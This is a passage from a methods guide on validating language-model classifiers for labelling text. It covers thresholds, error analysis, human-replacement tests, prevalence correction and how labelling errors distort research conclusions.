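3. Measure precision and recall on the fifth part at that threshold.
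4. Repeat until each part has been the test part once.

If no threshold meets the minimums in step 2, the user should report that and not relax them.

One hundred logs are enough to show that 0.5 is a bad threshold, but hardly enough to confirm that recall is at least 80%. If 30 of them contained failures and a model caught 24, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

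F1 is also only a proxy for the real aim, which is to reduce the cost of errors. A company that knows what errors cost can add up the cost of misses and false alarms at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. If the probabilities are well calibrated, it can skip this calculation and flag any ticket with a probability above 1 / (1 + r), where a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the threshold is about 0.05.

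### Sending doubtful answers to staff

Many companies plan to accept the confident answers and have staff check the rest. They can test this plan on the labelled sample. In the earlier calibration example, the classifier got 65 of 1,000 tickets wrong, but only 16 of those errors were among the 800 tickets with an average confidence of 0.99. If staff checked the other 200 tickets and corrected every mistake, they would remove the remaining 49 errors and raise overall accuracy from 93.5% to 98.4%.

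This plan depends on errors being concentrated among the doubtful answers, and how concentrated they are varies a lot between tasks. Ren and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on their tabular tasks, and found AUCs from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 0.9. The AUC was highest on tasks where the model was already good, so confidence is least useful on the tasks where staff most need it. On the empathy task in the re-runs, most of Jev's confident answers were wrong, so the plan would have let most of the errors through.

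A sample of 200 tickets is usually enough to catch a failure on that scale. Suppose 160 of the answers have high confidence and 157 of those are right. The true accuracy of the high-confidence answers is then between about 95% and 99%. After the classifier goes live, staff should still read a few of these answers at random, because errors in them would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Whether a model can replace a labeller

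The sample can also show how the model compares with people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for one of the human labellers. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For a company with three labellers, Ann, Ben and Cem, it works like this:

1. Leave out Ann. For each ticket, check whether Ann's label or the model's agrees with more of the labels from Ben and Cem. Many tickets will be ties.
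2. Compute the share of tickets on which the model did at least as well as Ann, and the share on which Ann did at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat for Ben and Cem, and correct for having run three tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers.

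Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the labellers are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They argue that experts cost more, so the savings justify a larger loss.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that, on 100 tickets, the model does better than each labeller on 5, worse on 15 and equally well on 80. The labeller then does at least as well as the model on a share of 0.95, and the model at least as well as the labeller on 0.85. The gap is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.044. If the company classes its labellers as experts, it uses ε = 0.2, and the model passes because the gap is 2.3 standard errors below ε, even though the model does worse than each labeller three times as often as it does better. With ε = 0.15, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors below ε and the model fails. In the original experiments,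 nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Anyone who uses the test should fix ε before seeing the results.

The test is also weak when a category is rare. If one ticket in 100 is urgent, a program that never flags anything ties with the labellers on almost every ticket and passes easily. Something similar happened with ratings of whether summaries were consistent with the original text, where people had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B also gave most summaries the top score and passed, while better models that used the scale more evenly did not. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that weights the labels to correct for this.

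They also warn that a user can make the test easier to pass by recruiting careless labellers. A pass is therefore informative only if we also know how much the labellers agree with each other.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removes this requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recomputes the chance-corrected agreement. The model passes if disagreement (one minus that agreement) very probably rises by less than 10%.

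They ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). When each model used its best prompting method, that rose to 95 (47%), although picking the best method on the same items slightly favours the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. For models that passed with 300 items, about 100 were often enough.

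One dataset, of small photographs, has independent gold labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

High human agreement did not guarantee a pass. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one in three of their labels with a model's lowered agreement to 0.61 at best. A pass also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher. Tests that rely on human labels also can't detect mistakes that people and the model share.

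Passing means the model is about as good as another person from the same pool. This helps a research team decide whether to hire a fourth assistant. A company that wants to automate its queue also needs to know how many urgent tickets the model will miss. A poor model can look acceptable if the three people it is compared with often miss urgent tickets too.

### Checks without labels

Several methods are meant to make labelling unnecessary. The easiest is to run the model several times and check whether its answers agree. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports agreement of 0.994 to 0.996 across five runs of a model that rated consultation submissions, but warns that "consistency is not validity".

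Asking several different models is somewhat better, but they can share mistakes too. *CausalVerify* (2026) used the consensus of four language models as reference labels for the statistical method in published papers. A person labelled 30 of the papers without seeing any model's answer. The models had reached a consensus on 25 of these, and the person's label matched it on 18 (72%). Some of the mismatches may be the person's errors, since nobody else labelled the papers by hand.

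Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a more elaborate check. If a label captures a text's meaning, a model that receives only the label and a description of the text's topic and style should be able to write something similar. The test works as follows:

1. The model labels a text, for example as "negative".
2. It writes 100 new texts with that label, on the same topic and in the same style.
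3. An embedding model measures how similar each one is to the original, and the program averages the results.
4. The program repeats the comparison with generated "negative" texts in place of the original, to see what similarity is normal.
5. The label fails if the original's average similarity is in the lowest 5% of that range.

The method also has two prerequisites. The model must assign the intended label to at least 90% of the texts it generates, and texts generated from different labels must be clearly distinguishable.

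These prerequisites are useful in themselves. On a five-point sentiment scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled two of five test passages "mostly negative". When it wrote its own "mostly negative" texts and labelled them, it chose that label only 5% to 7% of the time. A user who sees this should merge the categories the model confuses or define them better.

Hansen also ran the full test on two samples of 100 sentences from Financial PhraseBank. The table compares the share of the model's labels that passed with the share that matched the human labels.

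| Sentences | Passed the reconstruction test | Matched the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement among people | 82% | 92% |
| Low agreement among people | 68% | 65% |

The totals are fairly close, but the two methods often disagree about individual sentences. Wherever the model and the people differed, the people had chosen "neutral". About half of these sentences passed the test when the model had called them positive, and all of them passed when it had called them negative. Hansen suggests that people choose "neutral" when unsure, and that the model detected news that could move a share price. That may well be right for some of the sentences.

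The more serious problem is that the test is circular. Hansen acknowledges that it can't detect a model that confuses two labels both when classifying and when writing, but considers this very unlikely. A milder version seems quite likely. If the company sends payment crashes to billing but the model classifies them as technical, it will also write similar tickets under the "technical" label. The test compares the label with the model's own use of the category, so it can't reveal that the company's annotation conventions differ. Models may also refuse to write some texts that they can label, such as hate speech.

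Ren and colleagues found that the best simple predictor of how well a model will do on a whole task was how widely its probabilities spread over the unlabelled items. A model that can't tell the classes apart often gives nearly every item the same probability. On their 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of the probabilities explained 60% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o but only 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.72 across all 316 tasks and 0.84 on those where the standard deviation of its probabilities was at least 0.4.

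Other signs were weaker. GPT-4o's ratings of its own skill, based on a description of the task, were somewhat informative, but the smaller models' ratings were unrelated to their results.

The spread is easy to compute and worth checking, but its limits matter for the ticket queue. The tasks tested were tabular, and most had fairly common outcomes. If 1% of tickets are urgent, the answers of even a perfect classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.4 would reject it. Some tasks with a wide spread also had poor results, since a model can give extreme scores that are wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend using the spread to decide which tasks to try first or drop, but still ask for labelled data before any consequential use.

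### How often researchers check

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025 for measurements made with a prompted language model. They found 50 such tasks in 27 papers, nearly all of which involved labelling. The papers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks. In one paper, a model labelled headlines for four concepts, but the researchers checked its labels for only the most important one.

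For 39 tasks, the researchers compared the model with reference labels, but only 30 of those comparisons involved human data. Some comparisons used off-the-shelf software, such as programs that count emotional words, and in most of these papers the researchers had not checked whether the software worked on their texts. For 6 tasks, the researchers did not report how well the human labellers agreed. For 29 of the 50 tasks, they had not defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase, which makes it hard to say what a correct label would be.

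Desai and colleagues also criticise very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. A sample of 50 would be just as inadequate for a collection of 5,000 posts, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample size. An accuracy of 90% measured on 50 posts has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Other fields have similar gaps. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that analysed students' comments on teaching, many of them with older methods. Only 12.8% reported agreement between labellers, and 7.8% reported a test on outside data. In software engineering, *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) examined 69 research tasks done with help from a language model. For 43.5% of the tasks, the paper describing the task mentioned at least one way the model might threaten the validity of the results. These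 are counts of what papers report, and some researchers may have done checks they did not write up.

If a study publishes its labelled sample and the model's answers, readers can compute recall, confidence intervals and the effect of another threshold, even if the study reports only accuracy. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends releasing each text with its label, explaining what every label value means, and reporting how the definitions changed during labelling.

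## Error analysis

Error analysis means reading a classifier's mistakes one by one and sorting them by cause. A labelled sample gives only the error rate, and different causes need different repairs. A better instruction can't correct a wrong gold label. If the classifier made a mistake because its input left out a customer's message from last week, switching to a stronger model won't supply that message.

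### Sorting 60 errors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the texts on which the classifier and the gold label disagree.
2. Read each one next to the codebook and note why the two labels differ.
3. Group the notes into causes and count them.
4. Repair the largest cause that has a cheap repair, then run the classifier again.

For example, the company with the ticket queue sets aside 400 labelled tickets to improve its instruction. The classifier picks the wrong team for 60 of them, so its accuracy is 85%.

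| Cause | Example | Errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | Staff send crashes at the payment screen to billing, but the instruction has no such rule | 21 | Add the rule |
| Model misreading | "The crash is fixed, but where is my parcel?" goes to technical | 12 | Add a worked example or try a stronger model |
| Missing context | "Same problem as last week" | 10 | Include the customer's earlier messages |
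| Wrong gold label | A labeller chose "delivery" for a refund by mistake | 8 | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous text | A customer reports both a crash and a double charge | 6 | Write a rule for such tickets or send them to staff |
| Formatting failure | The model writes "tech support", and the program finds no such team | 3 | Restrict answers to the listed teams |

Fourteen of the 21 convention errors concern the payment screen. If one added sentence corrects them all, accuracy rises by 3.5 points. Misreading is the next largest cause, but the 12 misread tickets may have little in common, so the company might do better to include earlier messages before trying to fix misreading. Correcting the eight gold labels adds 2 points to measured accuracy without any change to the classifier.

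Unstated conventions account for 35% of these 60 errors (95% interval 24% to 48%), and misreadings account for 20% (12% to 32%). Sixty errors give only rough estimates, which are enough to decide where to start but not to rank the smaller causes.

Assigning the cause is the hard part, because a reader who knows the gold label can nearly always think of a reason for it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, reduce this problem with a fixed rule. The reviewer asks whether the codebook, as written, settles the case:

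- If it clearly supports the gold label, the model made the error.
- If it clearly supports the model's answer, or if similar texts have different gold labels, the gold labels are at fault.
- If it is incomplete or contradicts itself, and a clarification would settle the case, the codebook is at fault.
- If only a new decision about the concept would settle the case, an expert has to make that decision.

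Researchers read five to ten misclassified texts for each pair of labels the classifier often confuses, and change the codebook only if the same faulty clause seems to explain most of those errors.

In one test, Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The model identified only 46% of the government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li found that nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had two different gold labels. No definition could match both labels, so they left the definition of government attacks on civilians unchanged.

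The mix of causes also varies between datasets. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) sorted the answers of Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, on the Pakistani reports and two other political datasets.

| | Violence in Pakistan | US protests | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers read | 24 | 50 | 62 |
| Correct | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Model misreading | 50% | 26% | 29% |
| Wrong gold label | 4% | 10% | 8% |
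| Damaged text or missing context | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Formatting failure | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| Other | 4% | 10% | 2% |

On the manifestos, which have 142 categories, the model often gave several labels or invented one. Restricting its answers to the list would prevent that, but would barely help on the other two datasets. Halterman and Keith had no separate group for errors caused by unstated conventions, so some of the "misreadings" may be cases where the codebook left out a rule.

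### Failures that an average hides

Errors are faster to read if they are first counted by category, because a classifier with a good average can still fail almost completely on one category. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) tested six language models on 2,000 events from the Global Terrorism Database, which has nine attack types. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 66%. The table gives F1 for six of the attack types, with ConfliBERT, a small model trained on labelled events, for comparison.

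| Attack type | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen2.5 14B | ConfliBERT (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Kidnapping | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Attack on facilities | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Armed assault | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Assassination | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Unknown | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

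A researcher who only counts bombings could use Gemini nearly as well as a trained model, which is not apparent from the 66%. On "Unknown", which makes up about 11% of the labels in the full test set, all three commercial models scored below 0.1, and the three open models scored between 0.12 and 0.17. Meher calls the test zero-shot, but the prompt in the appendix contains five worked examples. None of them is an "Unknown" event, which may have made the models even less likely to choose that label.

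"Unknown" holds whatever the other categories don't cover. A bombing report usually contains a word like "explosion", but no word marks an event as "Unknown". The prompt instructed the models to use it for vague or unclear descriptions, but didn't define how vague a description had to be. Given a report that assailants attacked a police post and killed two officers, a model can reasonably infer an armed assault, while a coder who requires the method to be explicit would choose "Unknown". Labelled examples show how vague a description had to be for the coders to choose "Unknown". ConfliBERT had thousands of them, but still labelled about 1,700 of the 4,328 "Unknown" events in the full test set as armed assaults.

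Tai and Li found the same weakness in the Pakistani codebook. "Other" had the lowest F1 of the 12 types, at 0.40, and the model classified 30% of the true "Other" reports as assassinations. The codebook described "Other" mostly as whatever fits nowhere else, while its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li gave "Other" two positive conditions: the report has too little information about the attacker and target, or the event lies outside all the other types. They also limited assassination to victims the attackers had singled out. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, which is still poor.

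Models can also overuse a catch-all category. In a second codebook, for statements about European Council summits, Llama found 82% of the "Descriptive" statements, which should assign no credit or blame, but only 59% of its "Descriptive" labels were right. One clause of the codebook put statements that Europe "must" or "should" act under "Descriptive", but another contradicted it by allowing politicians to claim credit for future actions. A company that adds a "none of these" option to its three teams should therefore define what belongs there, preferably with examples.

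### Whether models follow the written rule

Adding a missing rule helps only if the model follows it. Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of this, four of which need no gold labels. In these four, the researcher checks whether the model:

- answers only with labels from the codebook,
- gives the right label for a definition copied from the codebook,
- gives the right label for the codebook's own examples,
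- keeps its answers when the categories appear in a different order.

In one set of tests, all four small open models were sensitive to the order of the codebook, but three did well on everything else. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of order on reports of political events. Reversing the order of an otherwise unchanged codebook altered 21% of the answers from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while average accuracy stayed at about 62%.

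The other three tests use gold labels. In one, Halterman and Keith added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the text discusses elephants, and added a phrase supporting elephants to the text. They tested every combination of text and codebook, with and without these additions. A model that follows the rule should reject the category only when both additions are present, and the two models they tested did poorly. The company can try the same design on its payment rule without gold labels. It can run some payment crashes and some ordinary crashes with and without the rule, and check that adding the rule moves only the payment crashes to billing.

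The last two tests give the categories neutral names or swap the names, as Azizi and colleagues did. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, made a similar swap, so that the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". On 1,000 reports of US protests, Mistral-7B followed the moved definition 11% of the time and gave the original label 56% of the time. On 200 reports, Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tried, followed the moved definition 24.5% of the time and gave the original label 57% of the time. Training two smaller models on labelled examples improved their scores with the normal codebook. But when the definitions were moved, the training mostly made the models give the original labels more often, so a higher score does not prove that a model applies the definitions.

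Swapped names are rare in practice, and definitions help in normal use. In tests by He and colleagues, average macro-F1 was 0.46 with label names alone, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 after adding examples and rules for commonly confused categories. More text does not always help, though. Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports was 0.29 with names alone, 0.20 with names and definitions, and 0.53 with the complete codebook. None of these studies tested the large commercial models of 2026, which may follow rules more closely.

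Examples in the prompt can override a new rule. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of assassination and terrorism but left 20 labelled examples in the prompt unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.39 against the swapped definitions, and 0.79 after they relabelled the examples to match. Anyone who changes a rule should therefore update every example that follows the old one.

### Criteria that change during the reading

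Reading the errors often changes people's minds about what the categories should mean, so the gold labels may change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people revise their criteria as they read a model's outputs. The same thing happens in projects without a language model. According to Halterman and Keith, teams often develop codebooks during labelling, as hard cases come up and labellers ask questions.

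*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) points out that human annotators would ask what an unclear concept means, while a language model can return plausible labels even if nobody has defined it. The missing definition may then go unnoticed until somebody reads the model's answers.

The codebook omits many of the answers to such questions. For the summit statements, the original coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Tai and Li cite a later study in which independent coders, working only from the published codebook, reached about 0.43. Like those independent coders, a zero-shot classifier has only the codebook to work from.

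When a criterion changes, the old gold labels need checking, including those that the classifier matched. Suppose the company reads the six ambiguous tickets and decides that any ticket with both a fault and a disputed charge goes to billing. The sample may contain 12 more such tickets that both the labeller and the classifier assigned to technical. If the company relabels only the errors, those 12 still count as correct, and measured accuracy is 3 points too high.

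People may also change a criterion because the model's answer sounds reasonable. Agreement then rises, but the categories may no longer be the ones the company needs. Tai and Li put new decisions about a concept in a separate group, which keeps such changes apart from simple clarifications. As with labelling, the person who decides on a change should ideally not see the classifier's answer.

### How much accuracy it adds

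The main objection to error analysis, as with writing prompts, is that the next score on the same texts will be too high. In the example, 14 of the 21 convention errors come from one rule, but the other seven might each come from a different rule. Writing all eight rules could correct all 21 tickets and raise accuracy on this sample by more than 5 points. But most of the seven rare situations may not come up in the next 400 tickets, which will contain others.

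The remedy is again to compute the final score on a separate sample. *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) recommends 100 to 200 labelled texts for developing the prompt and another 100 to 200 for reporting its performance. If someone revises the prompt after reading the errors in the second set, the next score needs new texts.

Tai and Li's results suggest the size of the inflation. Their revisions raised the F1 for "Other" by 0.17 on the reports they had studied and by 0.11 on new reports, which they looked at only after finalizing the list of revisions. The interval for the gain on the new reports is 0.03 to 0.19, so the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

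The gain in overall accuracy is usually small. In the Pakistani data, the average F1 across all 12 types barely changed, and on the summit statements it rose from 0.65 to 0.68. The re-runs were similar. Šuppa and Kopčan gained 2.5 points by stating conventions, and Pangakis and Wolken gained only modestly by revising instructions. Training on labelled examples can add much more. In Halterman and Keith's experiments, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82, though that took about 21,000 examples. None of these studies compared error analysis with spending the same hours on labelling training data, so it is unclear which would better use a small team's time.

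A small average gain can still be worth having if it falls on the category that matters. Error analysis can also save a company from paying for a stronger model when the errors come from a missing message or a bad label. But the fixes don't always help another model. Tai and Li developed their revisions to "Other" and assassination with Llama, and these also helped Gemma-4-31B. A clarification of the summit codebook that they developed with Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.04 but lowered Llama's average F1 by about the same amount.

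## What classification errors do to research findings

Researchers often want a share or a comparison, such as what share of speeches oppose immigration or which party gives more of them, rather than the label of any single text. A classifier's mistakes cancel out in a total only if there are as many misses as false alarms, and when a category is rare, false alarms usually outnumber misses.

At the company where 1% of tickets are urgent, the classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate labels 94.9% of tickets correctly, but it labels 5.75% of them urgent, nearly six times the true share. Running it on more tickets would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

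### Correcting a reported share

Medical surveys have the same problem, because some healthy people test positive. The usual remedy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, works backwards from the reported share to the true one. If the true share is p, then

reported share = recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

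For the tickets, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the corrected share is often negative and that the formula treats recall and the false-alarm rate as exactly known, although both are estimated from a labelled sample. The table shows how much this matters when the true share is 1%.

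| What the company knows about the classifier | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| Both rates are exactly right | 1.0% |
| Recall is between 58% and 92% (it found 16 of 20 urgent tickets) | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| False-alarm rate is between 2.7% and 9.0% (it flagged 10 of 200 ordinary tickets) | −4.5% to 3.9% |
| False-alarm rate has risen to 6%, but the company still uses 5% | 2.3% |
| False-alarm rate has fallen to 4%, but the company still uses 5% | −0.3% |

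The false-alarm rate matters far more than recall because 99% of the tickets are not urgent. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled tickets, and the corrected share would still be uncertain by about 0.7 points. A company that has labelled 7,300 random tickets can count the urgent ones instead, which gives the share to within about 0.2 points. The correction works better for common categories. If half the tickets were urgent, the same uncertainty about the false-alarm rate would leave the corrected share between 47% and 51%.

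The correction failed completely in a case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle transactions. A language model that checks the agents' work flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the model flags nothing, the correction formula can only give an estimate of zero or less.

Researchers also have to assume that the error rates measured on a labelled sample are the same in the data they correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model had a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3% on 164 labelled pairs, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The 3% comes from three false alarms among 94 pairs, so the true rate could be from 1% to 9%, which their confidence intervals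 allow for. But none of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates are the same for such pairs.

### Comparisons between groups

A comparison between two groups can be misleading even if the classifier has the same error rates in both. Suppose 1% of tickets from free users and 2% of tickets from paying customers are urgent. The classifier labels 5.75% and 6.5% as urgent, so the paying customers' share looks only 13% higher when it is actually twice as high. With 5,000 tickets per group, gold labels would show a difference of about 4 standard errors. The classifier's labels show a difference of 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

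If the error rates differ between groups, the classifier can create a difference where there is none. Suppose 1% of tickets are urgent in both groups, but the false-alarm rate is 8% for paying customers, perhaps because they complain more forcefully. The classifier then labels 8.7% of paying customers' tickets as urgent, compared with 5.75% in the other group. With 5,000 tickets per group, this false difference is nearly 6 standard errors, and collecting more tickets would make it look more certain.

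The Zephyr model in Kotte's audit got the overall share of hateful tweets exactly right only because its misses and false alarms cancelled out. They may not cancel out within each group, so the share for a group could be wrong even when the total is right.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the effect of classification errors on a study of whether a new drug causes side effects. Three imaginary labellers read the notes of 10,000 patients, and a logistic regression estimated the drug's effect from their labels. The true coefficient was 1.0.

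| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gave the smallest error in the estimate. The other two had almost the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

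Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight downloadable language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, and the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all statistically significant. Ordinary noise in the models' scores may explain part of the difference, because noise shrinks effects measured in standard deviations. The model that agreed best with the raters (a correlation of 0.73) did not produce the effect closest to theirs.

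The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it connects them with bad news. The original labels, from crowd workers, indicated that it does. Some models reproduced this, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result. We can't tell which result is right. The models disagreed on up to two thirds of the news items, which suggests that "attributed to officials" was not defined well enough for anyone to label it consistently.

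### How often conclusions change

Two studies are too few to show how common such reversals are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including tasks on stance, ideology, misinformation and humour. Eighteen models, from one with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

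Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts. For example, one is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and another is that tweets mentioning Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. The researchers tested each hypothesis once with the gold labels and once with each set of model labels, then checked whether each set of model labels led to the same conclusion as the gold labels at the usual 5% significance level.

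| Labels from | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The false positive rate is a percentage of the hypotheses for which the gold labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed effects are percentages of the hypotheses for which the gold labels did show a significant difference. The overall risk weights the two groups equally.

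Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects but produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. Random labels rarely produce a false positive, so a false positive rate of 26% means the models' errors often differ between the groups being compared. When GPT-4o found a real effect, its estimate of the effect's size was still off by an average of 41%. For the smallest Llama, the average error was 77%.

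These rates depend on treating the gold-label result as the truth, but that result is itself an estimate. Some "false positives" may be real differences that the gold labels narrowly failed to detect. When the gold labels give a p-value of 0.051, a few different labels are enough to change the conclusion. The risk of error was highest near the significance threshold, where the false positive rate approached 70%. But errors remained common far from the threshold, and the main estimates changed little in checks that allowed for uncertainty in the gold-label results.

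It was hard to predict which conclusions would be wrong. The risk ranged from 5% for humour to more than 65% for some models on ideology and framing. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression with the task, the model, its F1, the prompt style, whether there was a significant difference and how close the result was to the threshold. Together these factors explained only 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, more than half came from whether there was a significant difference, 21% from the task, 8% from F1 and almost none from the prompt style.

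Higher accuracy reduces the risk of wrong conclusions, which usually exceeded 40% when F1 was below 0.5. But on one yes-or-no task about essays, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among human labellers did not indicate low risk, and passing Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model can replace a labeller did not either. That test does not check whether errors differ between the groups in a study.

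### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Researchers who want a particular result can try several models and prompts and report only the combination that produces it. Among hypotheses with no significant difference in the gold labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Among hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, researchers could still produce a false positive or hide a real effect in about 70% of cases.

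The first two figures are less surprising than they look. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The ease of making these attempts is worrying, because a researcher might run all 90 in an afternoon and a reader of the finished paper would see only one. Hiring 90 teams of labellers would be expensive and hard to hide.

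Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. This prevents researchers from reporting only the results that suit them, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

### When people disagree too

The models in that test are old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from late 2026. The closest reply is from Nakamura and colleagues, whose study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They argue that when a model disagrees with a human label, researchers shouldn't automatically count it as the model's error.

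Three doctoral students and the models applied the same codebooks to texts from the 14 political science studies mentioned earlier. On the seven studies where the students agreed most, chance-corrected agreement among them averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had agreement of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven, agreement among the students was 0.28, and those models' agreement with them was 0.29 to 0.44. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and it rose for most of the newer models too.

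The students had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat one person's labels as the truth. Findings based on such vague categories would be fragile whoever did the labelling.

It doesn't resolve the main concern about group comparisons, though, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its errors in one group. Ambiguity also can't explain all the wrong conclusions in the earlier test, because when a dataset had several labels per text, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which the human labellers disagreed.

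Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing every ambiguous text into a category. Suppose a model labels 30% of speeches "emotional", and 10% of all speeches are ambiguous, including some that the model labeled emotional. If those make up half of the ambiguous speeches, the share of emotional speeches ranges from 25%, counting none of the ambiguous ones, to 35%, counting all of them. The range is always as wide as the share of ambiguous texts, so it is of little use for a category that covers 1% of texts. Researchers judge ambiguity by hand in a random sample and use disagreement between models to estimate it in the remaining texts.

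### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also combine many model labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the classifier's average over a large set of unlabelled texts and subtract its average error on a small labelled sample:

estimate = average of f over N unlabelled texts − average of (f − y) over n labelled texts

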